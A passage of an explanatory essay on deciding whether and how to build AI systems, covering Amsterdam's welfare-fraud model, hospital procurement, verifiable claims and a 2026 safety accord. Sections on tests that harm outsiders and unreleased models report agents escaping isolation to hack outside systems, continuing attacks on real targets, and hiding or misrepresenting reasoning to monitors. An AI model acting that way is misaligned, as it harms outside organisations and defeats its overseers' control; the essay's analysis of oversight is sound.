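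The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city dropped age and some other variables in response to the council's criticism. In March 2022 the council still asked for the whole experiment to end, calling it disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

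#### The results

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on applications from the year to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It measured fairness by the share of each group that the model flagged by mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives this share as 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. Another common measure, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged by mistake, was higher for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch ones (33.3%). The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

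To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. This almost closed the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city then ran the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

| Who screened | Whom they wrongly flagged more often | How well the screening worked |
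|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants; women | They flagged about 7% of people |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; men, by 14% | The bias stopped the city from using it |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally | 20% more accurate than caseworkers |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants; women, by 22% | More investigations, and no better than caseworkers at choosing cases |

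Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants, so the threshold score for flagging someone was probably too low. The city could easily have raised that threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city gives a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is fair, since the model wrongly flagged only some of the 1,600 applicants and chance could explain part of the differences. On performance, the journalists' account is more convincing because they published their data and code, although the city ran the tests that produced their figures.

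The accounts also differ on the pilot's design. According to the joint article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse's technical report says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left the city unable to compare the two directly on the same applications.

#### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need to justify that risk. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that month because his staff could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

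Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because of its results, whereas the Participation Council had objected to its purpose. A fairer and more accurate model would have addressed his concern but not the council's. The pilot is therefore good evidence that this model was not ready, but it cannot settle whether a city should score welfare applicants at all.

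### Reasons not to build

Amsterdam took four years to reach its decision. Four tests can help an organisation decide sooner, and often more cheaply.

Whether a system should be built or released depends partly on whether it works. Raji and colleagues complain that people argue about the ethics of AI products before anyone has shown that the products do anything useful. They studied 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021. Some of the systems had impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals by their faces. Other tasks were impossible in practice because the necessary data did not exist. For example, software that predicts where crimes will happen learns from police records, which depend on where victims report crimes and where officers patrol. An impossible task is a reason never to build a system, while poor engineering or a missing safety feature is a reason to wait until someone has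 fixed it.

A fairness audit can distract buyers from this test. Narayanan notes that companies selling AI hiring tools advertise the bias audits they have passed, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its tool's scores predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video, one such tool gave the candidate a much higher score.

The next question is whether a prediction is a fair basis for the decision. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future, and then decides how to treat them on that basis, should be presumed illegitimate until its developer justifies it. In the paper's invented example, a state drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses teenagers whom a model predicts will avoid accidents. Families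 move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and the teenagers who fail cannot find out why. The paper also examines eight prominent real systems and reports at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each, including poor stand-ins for what the developer wanted to measure and the lack of an effective way to challenge a decision.

This is a strong case for making developers justify such systems, but not for banning them, because human judgement can also be inaccurate and biased, as Wang and colleagues accept. Smart Check is a borderline case. It estimated whether an application already contained errors, rather than what the applicant would do later, but it shared several of the flaws, including training data that did not represent the people it was used on.

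It also helps to ask whether something simpler would do. *Lessons Learned*, from MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, advises teams to begin by asking whether they need AI. According to Wang and colleagues, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. Sometimes a different aim would be better. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

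Finally, an organisation should ask whether the people affected accept the system. MITRE suggests giving them a vote on what would count as success. Amsterdam let the Participation Council influence which variables the model used, but carried on when the council rejected the project. Giving those affected a veto would go too far, since taxpayers also have an interest in preventing fraud and people rarely welcome being investigated. But if the people who would be harmed by the system's mistakes object to its purpose, the organisation should answer that objection before spending more on the design.

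### If someone else would build it anyway

Developers often argue that if they refuse to build a system, somebody less careful will. This justifies building it only if a less careful rival is likely to do so and the careful version would replace the rival's rather than add to it. Neither was true in Amsterdam, where nobody else could screen the city's welfare applications. The argument is more plausible in a market with several able competitors, but even there a careful company may speed up its rivals by showing them what is possible.

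Refusal can also influence other people. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener announced that he would stop publishing work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He could hardly have expected to stop weapons research by himself. In a letter that Ruster quotes in *Responsible AI Practices*, he explained that he was making his decision public so that other scientists could make their own.

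A more serious objection is that refusing to build or release a system withholds its benefits. Amsterdam had projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. These benefits depended on a working model, which the city never had. Even so, Berkers was right that stopping has consequences. Amsterdam still had biased caseworkers, and an organisation that rejects a system should say what it will do about the original problem.

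### When the question becomes one of release

Unlike Smart Check, which had a single purpose, a general-purpose model can draft a reply to a patient, prove a theorem or break into a computer. The question of whether its purpose is acceptable therefore has no single answer. Its developer instead has to decide who may use each of its abilities, and with what safeguards.

Withholding a model protects people only while others cannot match it. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who doubted that the staged release achieved much because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

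Developers restricted access to their models to different degrees in 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public until it had better safeguards, because the model could find software flaws and write code to exploit them (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed a "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains such exploratory models (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

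People inside the leading AI companies now fear losing control of highly intelligent AI, a fear that Raji and colleagues called "extremely premature" in 2022. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. According to these sources, staff found the models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

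An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

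The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees share these doubts or examine the tests behind them. Still, employees have little to gain financially from casting doubt on their own company's best products, so the warnings deserve weight. A company that answers that it "may" hold back a release has committed to nothing. A more informative answer would name the test results that would stop a release.

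Anthropic is right that decisions other than release also matter. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Keeping models internal also reserves their benefits for a few companies. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A developer therefore has to justify separately each decision to train a model, use it internally, give it to selected customers or release it to everyone.

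### The hospital's decision

A developer's decision to release a model does not mean the model is suitable for a hospital. The board can apply the four tests to its own use of the model.

To work for the hospital, the tool has to save staff time without making replies worse. If staff need two minutes to write a reply themselves, writing 10,000 replies a day takes about 333 hours. Checking drafts at the hospital's proposed reading times takes about 56 hours. Even if staff discarded three drafts in ten and wrote those replies themselves, the total would be about 156 hours. The time saving looks real, but the board still needs evidence of how often the drafts are wrong and how often staff notice.

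An organization should not take the developer's word for how well a system works. Epic, a health software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed the tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, outside researchers measured 0.63, according to Wang and colleagues.

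Drafting a reply does not involve predicting a patient's future, so the second test gives the board no reason to object. That would change if the developer offered a feature that ranked messages by each patient's likelihood of needing emergency care, and the hospital answered the highest-ranked first. A ranking trained on past hospital visits might underestimate the needs of patients who had struggled to get care. Optum's ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients for extra care, had a similar flaw because it used the cost of past treatment to estimate medical needs. The board should treat the ranking as a separate system and refuse it unless the developer can justify it.

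A simpler tool might be enough for some messages. Suppose the hospital tries fixed templates on 500 old messages and they fully answer only 60, because patients often ask about several things. Templates alone would then leave staff with most of the work. The hospital should also ask whether a smaller model drafts as well as the developer's strongest one, since replying about an appointment doesn't require advanced capabilities such as hacking.

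The patients' panel might accept drafts about appointments and test results but object to drafts about symptoms. The board could then let patients choose, when they write, to have a reply written entirely by staff. If most patients chose that, the board would have learned that few wanted the system, and it should consider spending the money on more nurses.

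## Building a system in the right way

If the board goes ahead with drafts about appointments and test results, it should ask how each possible supplier built its model. A developer can wrong people while making an excellent product, for instance by taking their work without paying or by damaging a stranger's computers during a test. Improving the product doesn't help these people if they never use it.

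How a developer works is also evidence about qualities that the hospital cannot test. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, a trial on 500 old messages has about a 61% chance of containing no dangerous drafts, so a clean trial would be weak evidence that the system is safe. The hospital would learn more by also finding out how the developer searched for dosing mistakes and what it did when it found them. Careful work does not guarantee a good system, as Amsterdam learned from Smart Check, but without it there is little reason to think the developer has found the rare failures.

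### Where the data comes from

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic collected books to train Claude. From early 2021 the company downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. It could have bought books, but wanted to avoid what its chief executive called "legal/practice/business slog". For legal reasons, it later became more wary of training on pirated books, but it kept them. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

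Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each use of the books:

- Training Claude on them was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He found the training highly "transformative", and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work.
- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for.
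- Keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on it.

Anthropic had argued that its eventual purpose, training, justified the copying. Alsup rejected the idea that an "exciting end product" excuses every step behind it. He added that buying a book later would not absolve the company of stealing it earlier. Nobody could have discovered the piracy by using Claude, which might have written just as well if Anthropic had bought every book from the start.

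The parties settled before trial. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July. The authors kept their right to sue over Claude's outputs and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed in August, two by law firms seeking fees and one by an author who objected, among other things, to the exclusion of books without a registered copyright. That author has a point about the exclusion, because writers who get nothing for their unregistered books were wronged by the same download.

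Lawful sourcing can also be unfair. In spring 2024 Anthropic wrote to major publishers about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup held that copyright law does not entitle authors to a market for such licences, and compared training to a person reading and learning to write. On that view, a developer owes an author no more than the price of a copy. Authors can reply that no person reads millions of books and then sells writing to the public on demand, and a copyright ruling doesn't settle that moral argument.

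A developer that takes sourcing seriously can trace each dataset to a purchase, a licence or another legal basis, and can say what data it has deleted. A statement that it used "publicly available data" provides almost no assurance, because pirate sites are also publicly available.

### The people who label the data

Developers also depend on people who label examples, rate answers and write sample replies. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for toxic text. Their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, gave a higher range, up to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts, so the contract alone would have given a customer little idea of the wage. Sama offered counselling, but workers said sessions were rare and unhelpful.

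The filter's good purpose and its benefit to users did not compensate the people who read the material. A developer can show that it treated these workers properly by reporting their take-home pay, their hourly targets and how many of them used the support offered. A supplier code of conduct without figures from the workplace mainly protects the developer. The hospital also has a practical interest in how these workers are treated, because a clinician with 20 seconds to rate a draft will probably miss the same errors as a rushed nurse.

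### The people the system will affect

A company can appear to consult people by inviting them after it has fixed the design, choosing those who are likely to agree, and publishing a photograph of the workshop. If it really consulted them, it can name something they objected to and say what it changed or why it refused. For example, the developer of the drafting tool might report that patients disliked cheerful replies to worrying test results and that it had rewritten its instructions to the model.

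People have more influence when they can do something about being ignored. Ruster cites a proposal to give Indigenous users of an AI system a contract clause that lets them end the agreement if the system conflicts with their culture. The hospital could write a similar clause for its patients' panel, letting the group leave the contract without penalty if a new version of the model fails the panel's review.

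### Tests that harm outsiders

Developers test models to find dangers before release, but in 2026 some of these tests caused harm themselves. Developers check whether a model could help hackers by having it try to break into simulated computer systems, often without the usual safeguards. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models escaped their isolation in July and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. In late May, one internal team had already seen agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) reach the internet and leave messages for one another. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that team had seen. OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about and resumed testing, and within days the agents were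 online again. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The design of the test made the incident worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods, including attacks on outsiders. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and limits on internet access, and it devotes more computing power to monitoring its models' reasoning. It also locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

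OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, beginning in April. The company had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Neither firm noticed until July, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached had not noticed either.

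At first Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. However, one model had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest one stopped. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these testers had provided internet access deliberately, so an accidental connection could not be the whole explanation. Anthropic's later diagnosis fits the evidence better. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of August the company also blamed the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

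Anthropic paused some training and some security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It then changed its containment and monitoring, wrote new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

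#### The European inquiries

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

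The AI Act exempts research, so it may not apply to a model that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. Whatever it decides, the developers owed the organisations they harmed the same care. Before a test, developers should confirm for themselves that the model cannot reach real systems. During the test, someone who can stop it should be watching. If the test harms an outsider, the developers should tell the victim at once.

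### Review that can stop a release

A developer also needs people who can examine a system before release and refuse to let it out. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an internal audit for this purpose, drawing on practice in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. The auditors work for the company but not for the team that builds the system. For the drafting tool, the five stages might go like this:

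1. Scoping: the auditors ask what the tool is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
2. Mapping: they interview the engineers and other staff, and work out who made each important decision.
3. Collecting documents: they gather records of the data, the model and earlier tests, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they try to make the tool fail, for example with unusual dose abbreviations, and rate how likely and how serious each failure is.
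5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and draw up a plan for repairs, which managers use to decide about the release.

Internal auditors can see code, data and private discussions that a company might not show to outsiders, and they can start early enough to change the design. But their salaries come from the company whose product they may delay. If the product's manager can overrule them, they can only advise. They have real power if a refusal stands unless the company's board overrules it in writing. A company with such a process should be able to describe a release that it delayed or cancelled as a result.

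### Why staff often cannot act on their concerns

In a 2023 study that Ruster reviews, engineers identified a wide range of ethical concerns without an ethics checklist, but often lacked the power to resolve them. Some kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs, feared that other companies would blacklist them, or needed to stay employed to keep a visa. A friendly workplace did not always make it easier to speak up, and some engineers found it easier to raise concerns when they worked remotely and had fewer social ties to their colleagues.

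Specialists in responsible AI have related difficulties. Practitioners interviewed for a 2021 study said their work was often voluntary or unrecognised, and that managers acted mainly after outside pressure such as bad publicity. Ruster's review dates from 2025, but these two studies describe companies before or early in the generative AI boom.

Things may have got worse since then. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, Tollon and Vallor (2025) report that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter have all disbanded responsible-AI teams since that boom began. They think the race to sell generative AI weakened the commercial reasons for restraint. A company that disbands a team can keep the specialists and move them into product teams, as Meta said it was doing with most of its team in 2023. The specialists may then hear about problems sooner, but they also report to managers who want to release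 the product.

Another obstacle is the division of labour. Ruster describes developers who accept that a harm exists but think someone further along the supply chain should deal with it. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar problem, since each could have checked the internet connection. Anthropic then planned its repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible rule for any company that shares a task.

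Staff who object need someone other than their manager to go to, a deadline for an answer and protection from retaliation. A confidential hotline offers little protection if the company can punish people in other ways. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company apologised and dropped the terms. Buyers can learn more by reading a supplier's exit agreements than its statements about openness.

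### Avoiding box-ticking

Past experience supports critics of these procedures. According to Ruster, a study of the largest American companies in the 1990s found that most had adopted ethics policies but that they differed greatly in how far they put them into practice. A 2021 paper found little evidence that tools and methods for applying AI ethics had made AI systems easier to govern. Checklists can still help. A 2020 study found that fairness checklists gave individuals more power to act, but worked best when they fitted the way teams already worked and the organisation's culture supported them.

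Nobody has established which procedures reliably produce better systems, so a buyer has to reason from known failures. The incidents of 2026 suggest asking how long a warning takes to reach someone who can stop the work. At OpenAI, a warning from late May had not reached the right people by early July. It also matters whether anyone reads the records a company keeps. Anthropic had evidence of its first breach from April, but found it only when it looked in July. Other useful signs are whether staff check important assumptions for themselves, and whether a review has ever changed a product or delayed its release.

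A published code of ethics, the number of employees who have completed training, and a committee are much weaker evidence, because a company can have all three without changing any decision. A low number of reported incidents is ambiguous. Before July, Anthropic could have said truthfully that it knew of no such breaches.

Even an outside review may miss important events if its scope is too narrow. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit therefore excluded the warning in May, although OpenAI's own report covers that period.

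### Questions for the hospital's supplier

The hospital can put its questions to the developer in writing and make the answers part of the contract. Ruster describes a proposal for customers to demand documentation, training data and fair pay for data labellers in this way. The hospital should ask for dates, names of roles and examples:

1. Where did each main set of training data come from, and on what legal basis did you use it? Does it include patients' messages, and did those patients agree?
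2. Who rated or corrected the medical drafts? What did they take home per hour, and how long did they have for each draft?
3. Which patients, nurses or doctors did you consult before you fixed the design? What did they object to, and what did you change?
4. Have your tests ever affected anyone outside the company? How did you look for such cases, and how soon did you tell those affected?
5. Who can stop a release, and who can overrule that person? When did a review last delay or change a product?
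6. When an employee last reported a serious safety concern, how many days passed before someone with the power to act on it replied? May departing employees criticise the company without losing pay or shares?
7. If one of our nurses reports a dangerous draft, who will read the report, and how quickly can they change or withdraw the model?

Some answers will be confidential. A small developer may have no formal audit team, but it can still name the person who would stop a release. If a supplier refuses to answer the fourth or seventh question even in private, the hospital should look for another supplier, because patients would bear the risk of whatever is being withheld.

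## Turning promises into claims that outsiders can check

A supplier could answer all the hospital's questions with statements such as "we take safety seriously". No outsider could show that such a statement was false, so the hospital would have little reason to believe it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asks developers for verifiable claims instead, "falsifiable statements" that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. Only formal verification seeks mathematical proof. The paper sorts the means of supporting claims into three groups:

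- Institutions: arrangements that change people's incentives or make their conduct easier to see, such as third-party audits, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and shared records of incidents.
- Software: features of the system itself, such as logs that help investigators reconstruct an accident, and methods for interpreting a model or protecting private data.
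- Hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing power for academics who want to check companies' results.

A supplier that claims it never reads patients' messages could support that claim by having an auditor inspect its working practices, keeping logs of who opens each message, and using secure chips to prevent its staff from reading the messages.

The paper also warns that some important claims cannot be verified. The hospital, for example, still owes its patients respect, even though it cannot measure respect. The paper adds that governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

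### Rewriting one promise

Suppose the hospital's website reads, "We carefully check every AI-drafted reply to keep our patients safe." A patient who received a wrong dose could not show that the hospital had broken this promise, because a careful nurse can still miss an error. The hospital can make the promise checkable in five steps:

1. Subject: say who does what. Nurses check every AI-drafted reply that mentions a medicine.
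2. Threshold: say how well they do it. Nurses catch at least 95% of dangerous dosing errors. Nobody knows how many real errors they miss, so the hospital plants drafts with known errors and counts how many the nurses catch. The software stops these drafts from reaching patients.
3. Conditions: say when the claim holds. The planted drafts appear on ordinary day and night shifts. A pharmacist from outside the hospital writes them, and the nurses don't know which they are.
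4. Date: say when outsiders will know. The test runs for three months, and the hospital publishes the result a month later.
5. Consequence: say what happens if the claim turns out to be false. Staff go back to writing these replies themselves.

The website could then read:

> Between 1 March and 31 May 2027, our nurses will catch at least 285 of 300 dangerous dosing errors that an outside pharmacist plants in AI drafts during ordinary shifts. We will publish the result by 30 June. If they catch fewer, staff will write every reply about medicines themselves until the nurses pass a new test.

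Nurses who really catch 97% of such errors would pass this test about 98% of the time, while nurses who catch only 90% would pass less than 1% of the time. A pass would therefore be strong evidence that the nurses catch more than 90%.

The new claim is much narrower than the old promise. It doesn't cover missed symptoms or heartless replies to frightened patients, so the hospital would mislead people if it advertised the result as proof that the whole service was safe.

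### When evidence should change a mind

A good result supports a claim only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For a developer that passes a test:

P(careful | pass) = P(pass | careful) × P(careful) ÷ [P(pass | careful) × P(careful) + P(pass | careless) × P(careless)]

P(careful | pass) is the probability that the developer is careful, given that it passed. Suppose the hospital starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer is careful, as if it had picked one at random from 100 careful and 100 careless developers. If 95 of the careful developers and 80 of the careless ones pass, 95 of the 175 that pass are careful, or 54%, so the hospital learns almost nothing from a pass. If only ten careless developers pass, 95 of the 105 that pass are careful, or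 90%.

| Test | Careful developers that pass | Careless developers that pass | Chance that a developer is careful after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Demanding | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Failing the easy test should change the hospital's mind far more than passing it. It would take about 13 easy passes to provide as much evidence as one pass in the demanding test. That figure assumes the tests are independent, but a careless developer that knows how to pass one easy test can probably pass others like it.

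The hospital's initial confidence in the developer also matters. If the hospital had thought there was only a 10% chance that the developer was careful, a pass on the demanding test would raise this to 51%. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same certificate and disagree about whether to buy.

These percentages are invented, and a real buyer rarely knows them, but it can still ask how a careless developer would have done and how many developers have failed. It also has to ask about unpublished results. Suppose a developer takes the demanding test ten times and publishes only its best result. If each attempt is independent, a careless developer has a 65% chance of passing at least once, and the hospital's confidence should be about 61% instead of 90%.

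### How to interpret silence

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out a theory of what buyers should conclude when a seller publishes nothing. Suppose five developers have models that make 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dangerous mistakes in every 1,000 drafts. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, but none can fake it.

If all five developers keep quiet, buyers assume that each makes the average number of mistakes, 3. The developers with 1 and 2 mistakes look worse than they are, so they publish. Buyers now assume that the silent developers average 4, which gives the one with 3 mistakes a reason to publish. The developer with 4 then publishes to avoid being confused with the one with 5. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can infer its figure from its silence. On this theory, governments would not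 need to force developers to disclose.

The theory depends on conditions that AI developers often do not meet. Disclosure has to be cheap. If the developer with four mistakes would spend more on proving its figure than it would gain, it will keep quiet too, and buyers will not be able to tell the two bad developers apart. Details of a developer's security may also be too dangerous to publish. Finally, buyers have to be able to check the figure, or the worst developer will claim to make one mistake.

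Buyers must also know that the developer has the information. Outsiders may not be able to tell a developer that never counted its dangerous mistakes from one that counted them and kept the result secret, which can reward a company for not counting. Buyers can reduce this problem by asking whether the developer ran a test, as well as what the result was.

Finally, buyers have to notice the silence and become suspicious. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in the laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player could not lie and earned more when the guess was higher, while the second earned more when the guess was accurate. In theory, the first player should have revealed every number except perhaps the lowest.

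In practice, players showed high numbers and hid lower ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high, so players benefited from hiding bad news. Guessers became more sceptical when they received repeated feedback about the true numbers, but a hospital that buys an AI system every few years has few chances to learn this way.

A laboratory game is much simpler than buying software, but Alan Mathios (2000) found a similar pattern in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994, low-fat salad dressings carried them and most of the fattier ones did not. Once the law required labels on all dressings, the fattiest lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not realized a missing label usually meant a dressing was high in fat.

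A hospital can send each supplier a form that lists every test result it wants, which makes missing results easier to notice than they would be in a brochure. The supplier should have to write "not tested" or "tested but confidential" wherever it gives no result, and the hospital can treat an unexplained blank as a bad result.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

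1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
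4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A promise can create a moral duty without enforcement, but other people can hold a company to its promise only if they can find out when the company breaks it.

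The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five dated commitments that followed. The table adds three undated promises from the accord.

| Commitment | Deadline | Could an outsider tell that a company had broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | None | Sometimes. One confirmed break-in would be enough, but victims may not notice it. |
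| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Hardly. A company could give existing staff a new title. |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Only if outsiders can ask the auditor. |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes, although the roadmap could contain very little. |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company shows someone the standards. |
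| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | No. A company whose committee never met could say that it had aimed to. |
| Fix the problems that the teams and auditors find | None | Only if someone reveals the problems. |
| Meet regularly to set standards | None | Hardly, because "regularly" could mean monthly or every few years. |

Of the five dated commitments, outsiders can check only the roadmap without help from the company or its auditor. The weak wording about the board committee comes from the White House itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December and received the first report in 2029 would still have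 met its commitment.

The promise about hacking is much stricter, because a single incident like the ones three of the signatories had already disclosed would break it. But outsiders would often depend on the company to report its own failure, as two of Anthropic's victims did. The task force might improve this. At its first meeting, in October, it asked Emil Michael, the official from the Pentagon dispute, to establish ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Outsiders would gain most if the reports became public.

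Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Keeping those promises would therefore be weak evidence of a change in conduct.

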